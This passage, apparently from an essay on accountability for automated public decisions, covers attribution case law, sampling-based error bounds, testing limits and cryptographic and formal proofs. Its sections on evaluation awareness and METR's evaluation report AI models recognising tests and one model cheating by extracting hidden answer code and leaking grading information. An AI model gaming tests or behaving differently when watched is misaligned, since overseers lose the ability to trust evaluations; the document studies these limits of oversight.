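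Justice Kerr dissented. The majority had taken their test from *Semunigus*, an earlier case in which a refugee tribunal member had certainly made up his mind and the dispute was about when his decision became final. Kerr saw no reason to turn a description of how people usually decide into a requirement for every decision. He preferred to ask whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter, then signed and sent it without noticing a typist's mistake, the office could not have disowned it. Kerr also doubted that the problem would stay rare, because agencies already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk.

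I find the dissent more convincing, although the majority's argument is stronger than it may seem. The statute allowed the office to waive interest only if it was satisfied of certain things, such as special circumstances that made a waiver fair, and nobody had been satisfied of any of them. But that seems to make the waiver unlawful rather than nonexistent. Kerr noted that the office could have argued that its decision was invalid, which would have required it to identify a legal error, but chose not to. Instead it argued that there was no decision, and for that it could rely on an official's evidence about his own thoughts, which Pintarich and his bank had no way of knowing when they read the letter.

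The court dismissed the appeal and ordered Pintarich to pay the office's costs. It also refused to let him argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on, because he had not raised these points at trial. Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018) reports that the High Court refused him permission to appeal that October. So he still owed whatever interest the office had not agreed to waive.

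Pintarich's case involved a person and a badly chosen template, not a fully automated decision. But if a court applied the majority's test literally to a fully automated process, it would find that there was no decision, because no official reaches a conclusion about the case. Huggins (2021), in *Addressing Disconnection*, counts this emphasis on a human mental process among the features of administrative law that are hard to reconcile with automation. The majority accepted that their test might not suit every issue, so a later court could limit its scope.

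Deeming rules therefore matter to the citizen. Suppose the benefits system grants a claim and pays it for six months, and the office then demands the money back because nobody had considered the file. Under a deeming rule, the director cannot deny that she made the decision. She can still argue that it was wrong in law, but she has to show the error. A deeming rule might not have helped Pintarich, though. Section 495A covers decisions that a program makes, and the tax office could have replied that its program had only printed a letter.

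### When advice becomes a decision

Deeming rules cover cases where nobody looked at the file. When a person approves or rejects a machine's recommendation, that person is the decision-maker at least on paper, and courts check in quite different ways whether this is true in practice.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin case about the secret COMPAS score, Eric Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy, and that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score but set limits. A judge may not use it to decide whether to send somebody to prison or for how long, may not treat it as the determining factor, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Judges must also receive written warnings with the score, including one that some studies raise the question of whether it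 wrongly rates minority offenders as higher risks. Loomis's trial judge had said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this.

But the limits depend heavily on the judge's own account of his reasons. Suppose a judge is inclined towards four years in prison, sees a high score and settles on six. He can truthfully cite the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record as reasons for six years. He may sincerely believe that the score made no difference, and an appeal court would have no way of telling whether it did.

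The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. That year the Kansas Court of Appeals was stricter about disclosure in *State v. Walls*. A trial court had used a different risk assessment to set the terms of a man's probation and refused to show him the details. The appeal court held that this denied him due process, because he could not challenge the accuracy of answers he had not seen.

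European judges have approached the problem through data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such a decision and for laws that authorise it with suitable safeguards. An organisation could apparently avoid the article by having an employee approve each output.

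In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that gives people credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted the information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people could get an explanation from neither company, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to tell them.

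In February 2025 the same court decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used to reach the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

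Both rulings concern private companies, but Article 22 also applies to public bodies. If a benefits office's caseworkers nearly always follow a contractor's score, a court could treat the score as the decision. I think this is a better test than the one in *Loomis*, because it is easier to establish what caseworkers do with a thousand scores than what went through one judge's mind. It is imperfect because a high rate of agreement may also mean that the scores are good. The office would have to show that caseworkers examined the files and changed the result when the score was wrong.

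The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules generally permit significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention if they ask. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims contain. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as such involvement.

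Much depends on what counts as "meaningful". One caseworker who spent thirty seconds on each file could approve all 800 of the benefits office's daily decisions in under seven hours. Her name would be on every decision, but she would hardly have time to read a payslip, let alone notice that it included back pay. Her review would not meet Sales's standard, which requires the official to have considered the relevant data. If it is not meaningful under the 2025 Act either, the claimants are entitled to the safeguards for automated decisions.

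### What attribution leaves open

Rules of attribution help people with a grievance. The refused claimant knows whom to take to court, and the director cannot reply that the computer made the decision. The court can treat the refusal as the director's act, find it wrong in law and set it aside, without asking whether anybody was careless. The Albanian Constitutional Court's remark that responsibility stays with the body the law gave the power to has much the same effect.

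Compensation is more difficult. In English law, a claimant does not usually get damages just because a public body acted unlawfully. She must also prove something more, such as negligence, which depends on what people knew and what they should have done. The law can treat the director as having refused the claim, but that does not mean the director knew, or could have known, that the system counted back pay as wages.

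The Singapore Court of Appeal had to separate an act from the knowledge behind it in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute between private parties. After a fault on a trading platform, one party's program sold cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market price. The other side argued the trades were void because the seller must have known the price was a mistake. The contracts were made by programs, which have no knowledge, so the court looked at what the seller's programmer had known and held that the trades were binding.

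If an engineer at the benefits office's contractor had noticed the problem with back pay during testing and told nobody at the office, the refusal would still be the director's decision, and the claimant would still have to challenge her. The engineer would be the only one who had known about the error, but he would have no role under the law that determines whose decision it was.

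## The difference between evaluation and verification, and what testing can show

A court that sets aside the back-pay refusal has settled one case. The parliamentary committee also wants to know how often the system gets claims wrong, and the director will probably answer with test results. To judge that answer, the committee has to distinguish evaluation from verification, although people often call both "checking the system".

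Evaluation means estimating how well a system performs from a sample of its behaviour. The office checks the system's decisions on some claims against the correct ones, then uses the share of errors to estimate how the system does on unchecked claims. Verification means establishing that a decision, or every decision a system makes, meets a specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct. Engineering standards often use "verification" more loosely, for any objective evidence that a product meets its requirements, which may include a passed test.

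### A good score and a wrong decision

Suppose the benefits system wrongly refuses all 2,000 of the year's claims that involve back pay and decides the other 198,000 correctly. An auditor who draws 1,000 claims at random will find about ten errors and correctly report that the system is about 99 per cent accurate. But the auditor would be wrong to tell a claimant whose case involves back pay that her refusal is 99 per cent likely to be right, because the system wrongly refuses every claim like hers.

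To verify her refusal, somebody needs a specification, such as a rule that the office must grant support to anyone whose regular monthly income, excluding one-off payments, is below £1,000. Her payslip shows £1,700, of which £800 is back pay, so her regular income is £900 and the refusal violates the rule. Somebody can check this without knowing the system's score or how the system works.

But this check does not cover the other 199,999 claims. It also depends on a correct specification, and her refusal would have passed if the drafter had forgotten to mention one-off payments. For a system that learned from past cases, it is seldom possible to prove in advance that every decision will meet such a rule, so public bodies rely mostly on evaluation.

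### The rule of three

The best result an evaluation can produce is a sample with no errors. How much this shows depends on the size of the sample.

Let p be the system's true error rate. Assume that the auditor's n cases are independent of one another, that each has the same chance p of being wrong, and that the auditor would notice any wrong decision. One case is correct with probability 1 − p, so all n are correct with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean sample would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians look for the error rate at which a clean sample would have only one chance in twenty:

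(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and the upper bound on the error rate is

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and it gives a 95 per cent confidence bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications among their patients. They give it for samples of more than 30.

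For the benefits office, with ten minutes to check each file, the rule gives these figures:

| Clean cases | Upper bound on error rate | Wrong decisions a year at that rate | Hours of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | 5,000 |

So a director who finds no errors in 3,000 cases can't rule out 200 wrong decisions a year. To bring that bound down to 20, she needs 30,000 cases with no errors, which would take one person about three years to check. A single error among the 3,000 raises the bound from 200 to about 316.

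The bound is easy to misread as a forecast. If the director starts out thinking every error rate equally likely, her best estimate after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2). After 3,000 clean cases, that comes to about 67 wrong decisions a year. Suppose her caseworkers would make 150. She would keep them if she compared that number with the bound of 200, but buy the system if she compared it with the best estimate of 67.

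*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions, and recommends using everything one knows instead. Prior knowledge can also count against the system. The contractor trained it on decisions by caseworkers who often misread payslips with back pay, so the director has reason to expect errors on those payslips before she tests anything.

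### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers faced the same calculation decades ago with much stricter targets. Civil aviation required some equipment to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that reliable would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years.

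Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that somebody with no prior opinion about a program, after seeing it run for a while without failing, should expect a 50:50 chance that it will run for as long again without failing. If we count claims instead of hours, 3,000 claims decided without an error give the director roughly even odds of a wrong decision in the next 3,000, which her office processes in under four working days.

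Fixing errors as they come up improves the system less and less, because the errors that turn up first are mostly the common ones. Later errors also take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to rule that out is another long run without failures. If the contractor updates the benefits system every quarter, the 3,000 clean cases from January are evidence about a version that the office no longer uses.

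The other is to have two separately built systems decide every claim and send any disagreement to a caseworker. If each is wrong once in a thousand claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same claim once in a million claims, or once every five years in this office. But if they go wrong on the same claims, the office still makes 200 wrong decisions a year. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Claims involving back pay seem to be hard in this way, especially if both contractors train their systems on the same old files.

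Butler and Finelli were writing about systems that take in several readings a second, and they accepted that slow systems are different. If a program handles one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same one-in-a-billion target would take 1.32 years of testing. They added that someone must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes far longer than running the program. In a benefits office, this checking is nearly all of the work of testing.

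Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with the view of Littlewood and Strigini (2011). Looking back on their argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence one can practically gather. Cheap computing had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but they thought the doubt had shifted to whether the test set-up and the method of checking the results could be trusted.

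Testing can therefore show, with considerable effort, that a system meets a target of 20 wrong decisions a year, but some targets for public decisions are too strict to test. Suppose parliament will accept only one wrong refusal in ten years, because people who lose this benefit lose their homes. That is one in two million claims. By the rule of three, the test would need six million cases without an error, which is thirty years' worth of claims.

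### When the sample stops resembling the caseload

A program does not wear out. Butler and Finelli point out that its answer to any given input is either right or wrong, and that errors seem random only because the inputs arrive at random. An error rate therefore describes how a system performs on a particular mix of cases, and it can change when the mix changes, even if nobody has touched the software.

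If a public-sector pay dispute ends in a settlement backdated by a year, back pay might appear in 10,000 of the office's claims instead of 2,000. The system's error rate would then rise from 1 per cent of claims to 5 per cent. The auditor's earlier figure was correct when she reported it, but it would no longer be useful to the committee. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

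Errors may also cluster in one group of people. If the auditor samples at random, the bound on the overall error rate still holds, but a low overall rate may hide a very high rate in a small group. Suppose 200 claimants a year have income from abroad. A random sample of 3,000 claims will include about three of them, and one sample in twenty will include none. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, the rule of three also works for subgroups if they are reasonably large. With only three cases, all free of errors, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on the group's error rate. The auditor can deliberately sample more of these claims, or check all 200, but only if it occurs to her that foreign income might cause errors.

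A related mistake is to count cases as independent when they are not. If the 3,000 test files come from ten large employers, and the layout of the payslip determines whether the system reads it correctly, then the auditor has tested only ten layouts. Ten clean results are consistent with an error rate as high as about 26 per cent among other employers' layouts, even if those ten were selected at random.

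Applicants adapt as well. Once a system has been deciding claims for a year, advice websites and dishonest claimants will have learned something about how it behaves. If it never asks for proof of rent below £400, some people will start to claim rent of £399. The auditor's pre-launch sample contains few claims like this. This is worse than an ordinary change in the caseload, because people are looking for the system's weak points and sending it more of the cases it handles badly. Adaptation can also reduce errors, for example if an honest adviser tells people to list back pay separately.

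Failures are hardest to notice when the office learns the outcome only for claims it approved. It keeps reviewing the people it pays, so it eventually discovers many who were not entitled. But people it refused drop out of its records unless they appeal. If one in twenty of the 2,000 people wrongly refused over back pay appeals, the office sees 100 errors, or 0.05 per cent of all claims, although the true figure is 1 per cent.

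An auditor can find wrongly refused benefit claims by deciding a sample of refusals again, because the facts that determine entitlement are in the file. This doesn't work when a system makes predictions. If a court keeps a defendant in jail because a program rated him likely to reoffend, nobody will ever find out whether he would have. The court could learn the program's error rate for such defendants only by releasing some of them.

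Finally, the rule works only if the auditor recognises the errors she sees. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a medical trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. An auditor who misses half of the wrong decisions has to double her bound, from 200 a year to 400.

### Systems that recognise a test

All of these problems arise even if the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the cars' software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed this.

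The rule of three's bound of 3/n applies to the error rate during tests. It does not bound the error rate in use if the system behaves differently there, however large the test sample.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately. Large language models have learned to recognise tests without anyone programming them to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) takes its title from a reply by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a test of whether it would flatter a user's political opinions. The evaluators described that test as somewhat clumsy.

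In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured more systematically how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some of each kind, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked directly, Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model notices unprompted, which assumes that the models answered honestly.

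Testers often look for evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This method is becoming less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, 4.6, by the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified the test 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Anyone who looked only at the spontaneous remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

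Recognising a test matters for the inference only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published experiments in which they edited a model's reasoning. According to Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing thoughts about being evaluated changed how often the model took covert actions. They also cite a 2026 study of openly available models in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers. Anthropic reported hints of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 but thought the effects on its behaviour were modest.

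Even so, a model's awareness of being tested can keep an evaluator from drawing conclusions. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo's account of its preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in the model, but its outputs mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's true tendencies without substantial further experiments.

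Researchers have tried to solve this by looking inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could use the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale for every model. This shows that the two kinds of prompt look different inside the model, but not necessarily that the model recognises a test.

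Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tested three families of methods for predicting from the model's internal activity whether the sign would appear. None did consistently better than chance. They regard this as an easy version of the task because their model relied on conspicuous cues, such as exam-style questions.

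This probably shouldn't worry the director of the benefits office much if her system only converts the boxes on a form into a decision. But suppose the contractor replaces it with a language model that reads claimants' letters, and tests that model on invented claimants with round incomes and perfect spelling. Such files would be easy to tell from real ones. The best precaution is to sample from real work. The office can run the new system on incoming claims while caseworkers still make the decisions, and later audit decisions the system has issued. Either way, the system handles an ordinary claim, and nothing in the file shows whether anyone will check the result.

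This precaution works less well for rare and dangerous behaviour, which may not show up in any practical sample of ordinary work. Testers have to construct situations to observe it, and a model may detect that these are artificial.

### A score that depended on the treatment of cheating

A system can also do well on a test by exploiting the test. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its "50 per cent time horizon".

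METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it tested with the same set-up. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it used hidden code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the tests METR would use to mark the work.

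METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the figure above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take a person 16 hours or more.

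METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also reviewed the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions and that both sides understood it to be about confidentiality. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR says nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight or accountability on which the public can rely. A forum in Bovens's sense could have demanded the information and published its own judgment.

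The three figures come from the same recorded behaviour, but they differ because METR had to decide what counted as completing a task. An auditor of public decisions has to make the same kind of choice. Suppose the benefits system refuses a claim that the law requires it to refuse, but only because it misread the claimant's reference number as her income. If the auditor looks only at outcomes, she will mark the decision as correct, and the fault will remain for the next claimant with a long reference number. If she counts the decision as an error, the score will fall even though nobody has lost any money yet. She needs to decide how to count such cases before she sees the results, or the director can choose whichever score is more convenient.

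## What can be verified about a public decision

An error rate describes many decisions at once, but the claimant who lost income support over her back pay wants somebody to check her own refusal. That person could check the software, how it applied the rule, the rule itself or the result, and an office can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### Four questions about one refusal

Suppose the benefits office's leaflet correctly states the statute's limit of £1,000 on regular monthly income, but the software applies the limit to the total on the latest payslip. The claimant's latest payslip shows £1,700, including £800 of back pay.

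| Question | What would settle it | Answer for this claimant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the authorised system run? | A record or proof that links the output to the approved version | Yes |
| Did it apply the announced rule to the right data? | Applying the rule to her file again | No, it used the payslip total |
| Is the rule lawful? | Legal argument, in the end before a court | Yes, the leaflet matches the statute |
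| Is the outcome right on the merits? | A fresh decision by somebody who knows the facts | No, her regular income is £900 |

An unauthorised system can also give the claimant the right result. This would happen if the contractor installed an update that nobody had approved and the update happened to handle back pay properly. The office would still have a problem, because the next unapproved update might be worse.

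In a claim like hers, once somebody has applied a lawful rule to true facts, there is no further question about the merits. The merits are a separate question where the law leaves the office a choice. For example, an official may lawfully refuse to waive repayment of an overpaid benefit even though most of her colleagues would have waived it, and a court will not usually intervene just because it would have chosen differently.

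### A sealed rule and a proof

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) describe how an office can show that it applied one fixed program to everybody while keeping the program and the files secret. They call their goal procedural regularity, meaning that the office announces its rules and applies them consistently.

Publishing the source code would be simpler, but tax cheats could then study the signs that trigger an audit. The files that explain a decision also often contain private data. Even a person who has read the published code may wonder whether the office used it in her case.

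Kroll and colleagues start with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a document in a sealed envelope. The office picks a long random number k, the opening key, and runs the program P and the key together through a hash function H, which turns any file into a short string:

A = H(P, k)

The office publishes the string A, for example in an official gazette. Nobody can work out the program from A. If the office later reveals the program P and the key k, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether it gives A. The office can't swap in a different program, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second program and key that give the same string. The random key matters most for secrets with few plausible values, such as a monthly income. Without it, an outsider could hash every plausible income and see which one matched.

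The office makes a commitment B to the data in the file when a claim arrives, and a commitment C to the outcome when it decides. These commitments alone don't prevent cheating, since the office could commit to nonsense or refuse to reveal what it committed to. A court could then assume the worst, but it would not know what had happened. So the office adds a zero-knowledge proof that the program in A, applied to the data in B, gives the outcome in C. The proof does not reveal the program, the data or the outcome.

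A checker can verify a calculation without seeing it. Many modern proofs express the steps as polynomials, which the checker tests at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the checker chooses from N possible points, a false calculation passes with a probability of at most d/N. For a degree of one million and 2^124 possible points, that bound is about 5 × 10^−32. Real systems combine several checks of this kind and add random numbers to the answers so that they reveal nothing about the file.

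The office publishes A in January. The claimant applies in March and receives B with her acknowledgement, then C and the proof with her refusal. The proof passes because the sealed program compares £1,700 with £1,000 and refuses her claim. She now knows that nobody changed the program after seeing her name. Because the data are her own, the office can also give her the key to B so that she can check the sealed figures against her payslip.

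But the refusal is still wrong, because the program in the envelope differs from the leaflet and the proof covers only the program. Kroll and colleagues accept this kind of limit when they say that procedural regularity doesn't show that the rules themselves are good policy. If the office lost a claim before making a commitment to it, the proof doesn't cover that claim either.

The commitment still helps the claimant if she sues. A court can order the office to open A, and an expert can find the line that uses the payslip total. The office cannot secretly correct the program and claim it was always right. Kroll and colleagues add that a proof can test a property of the rule, such as whether a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The claimant could ask for a proof that she would have been refused without the back pay. The office could not produce one,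 because the program would have granted a claim with an income of £900.

Secrecy is easier to defend for tax audits than for income support, where people ought to be able to read the rules that decide their claims. A benefits office should probably publish the program and keep only the files sealed.

### How far the proofs scale

It is easy to prove things about a program that compares two numbers. But a large language model performs billions of calculations for every token (a word or part of a word), and until recently, proofs about such models were very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *zkGPT* (2025), by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system that proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2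 in about 22 seconds.

In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. It proves about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor, and a checker needs about 17 seconds to verify a request of 1,024 tokens. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

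Producing a proof still takes far more computation than producing an answer. Anthropic measured about 72 to 94 times the processor time of ordinary software. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a factor of 41 to 50 for a model with 32 billion parameters, with a proof for 4,096 tokens taking 92.5 seconds and costing 6.4 cents. If each of the benefits office's 200,000 claims were that long, a year's proofs would cost about $12,800, occupy one processor for 214 days, and fill about 28 terabytes. An office that would otherwise need twenty caseworkers could afford this.

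Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, though, so they reveal some information about the model and the files. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's parameters, and the office would produce that many in 24 working days. This doesn't matter if anyone may download the model, but a contractor with a secret model would object. The office could show the proofs to an auditor but shouldn't publish them, because of what they reveal about the files. FlashProve hides the parameters, but it handles only 1,024 tokens, too few for many claim files.

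Both systems also produce proofs for a modified version of the model, which calculates with whole numbers, rather than for the original. Ordinary software rounds decimal numbers, so its results can depend on the order in which it adds them. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model, and that none matched its preferred token at every position. Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter model matched the original's preferred token at 86.3 per cent of positions. An office that wants such proofs would therefore have to decide claims with the whole-number version, and test that version too.

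*FlashProve-Next* (Song 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes leaving the ordinary software unchanged and proving only a random sample of its calculations. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation behind every reply and still pass. The method may be enough to catch a company that secretly switches to a cheaper model, but it can't show that a particular refusal followed from the claimant's file, because a small part of the computation might decide the claim. The proof also doesn't cover whether information from outside tools is true, so if the system looked up the claimant's wages in a tax database, a wrong entry would pass.

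Trusted hardware is a cheaper alternative, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it ran. Song objects that people must then trust the chip's manufacturer. A public body might reasonably accept that, since it already trusts the manufacturers of its computers, but a claimant could not check for herself whether the trust is deserved.

Proofs about large models are useful mainly because they connect a test to later decisions. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, notes that an auditor could confirm that the model in use is the one that outsiders evaluated. If the benefits office tested its system in January, it could prove in June that the contractor had not replaced it. But these proofs can only show which system ran on which input. If a court ordered the office to disclose the model, the court would see 32 billion numbers but no written rule about back pay.

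### Proving that a program follows a rule

Formal verification could have caught the back-pay error before any claim arrived. It uses mathematical logic to prove that a program has a certain property for every possible input, so it isn't subject to the limit on what an auditor can infer from a sample. Kroll and colleagues cite its use for aircraft software at Airbus and for the core of an operating system.

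Let t be the total on a payslip in whole pounds, and b the part that consists of one-off payments. The specification tells the office to grant a claim exactly when

t − b < 1,000

The program grants a claim exactly when

t < 1,000

A verification tool searches for inputs for which the program and the rule give different results. It would soon find one, such as a payslip for £1,000 that includes £1 of back pay. Once a programmer has corrected the program, the tool can prove that the two give the same result for every possible payslip, including those no employer has issued yet.

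A proof that a program is correct needs a specification to compare the program with. Kroll and colleagues warn that such a proof doesn't show whether the specification is detailed enough, lawful or socially acceptable.

The proof also assumes that b is correct. A person or program has to read a payslip that says "adj. Mar–May" and recognise £800 of back pay, and nobody has an exact definition of every label that employers use. An office can limit the problem by using a learned model only to read the documents, and a verified program to apply the rule. It could then send the claimant the figures before deciding. She could notice that the office had recorded her regular income as £1,700 much more easily than she could find a fault in a model.

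### "Reasonable" and "in the public interest"

An income limit suits formal verification because people who agree on the facts will nearly always agree on the answer. Many statutes use vaguer words. One might let the office waive repayment of an overpaid benefit if demanding the money would be unreasonable. A programmer could define "unreasonable" as demanding more than 10 per cent of the person's income, and a tool could prove that the program applies this test to everyone.

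Suppose a man is asked to repay 8 per cent of his income while travelling across the country every weekend to care for his dying mother. Officials who know all the facts may still disagree about whether the demand is reasonable. The proof about percentages is valid, but it does not show that the demand is reasonable, which is what the statute requires.

Whether a decision is "in the public interest" is usually even harder to verify. If one bidder offers a cheaper bridge and another would finish a year earlier, the better choice depends on how much a year without a bridge matters, and to whom. A legislature can settle such questions by fixing a number, which makes decisions easier to check but less responsive to unusual cases. Officials can't simply fix a number themselves, because the rule against fettering discretion requires them to listen to anyone who has something new to say.

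An office can still verify some parts of such a decision exactly. It can prove that its program never waives more than the legal maximum, or that changing the applicant's sex would not have changed the result. It can also show that the man's letter about his mother was in the file, but whether anybody gave the letter proper weight is a matter of judgment.

### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) want to use proofs much more ambitiously. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they propose combining a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification, assuming the model is right. They point out that society already requires high safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They argue that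 developers should have to show that their system is safe if it exceeds a certain level of risk or capability.

Critics of the approach doubt the model of the world more than the proof. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson objected that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can describe things like human bodies or societies accurately enough for the proof to carry over to them. Supporters reply that the model need not be complete, because it can allow for uncertainty and the proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. This helps with known uncertainties, but less with dangers that nobody thought to include in the model.

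FlashProve is a later advance, though a fairly modest one for this debate. Its developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove security properties of their protocol. Help Net Security reports that they still don't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match, and that the program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. Nobody proved that the 400-billion-parameter model gives safe or correct answers. That would have required a specification of a correct answer, which better tools for writing proofs will not supply.

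The objection about modelling the world is weaker for some public decisions than for the systems that worry Dalrymple and colleagues most. The claimant's entitlement to support depends on her file and the statute, so the office need not predict anything. But a system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend needs a model of his future, including whether he finds a job and who his friends will be. Parliament could therefore reasonably demand proofs for the part of a benefits system that applies the income limit, and other evidence for a risk score. It could require the contractor to supply the evidence in both cases.

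### Whether a machine's reasons verify its decision

If the benefits office used a language model, the model could write out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before answering. The claimant would receive a readable explanation, and the director might be tempted to treat it as a check on the decision.

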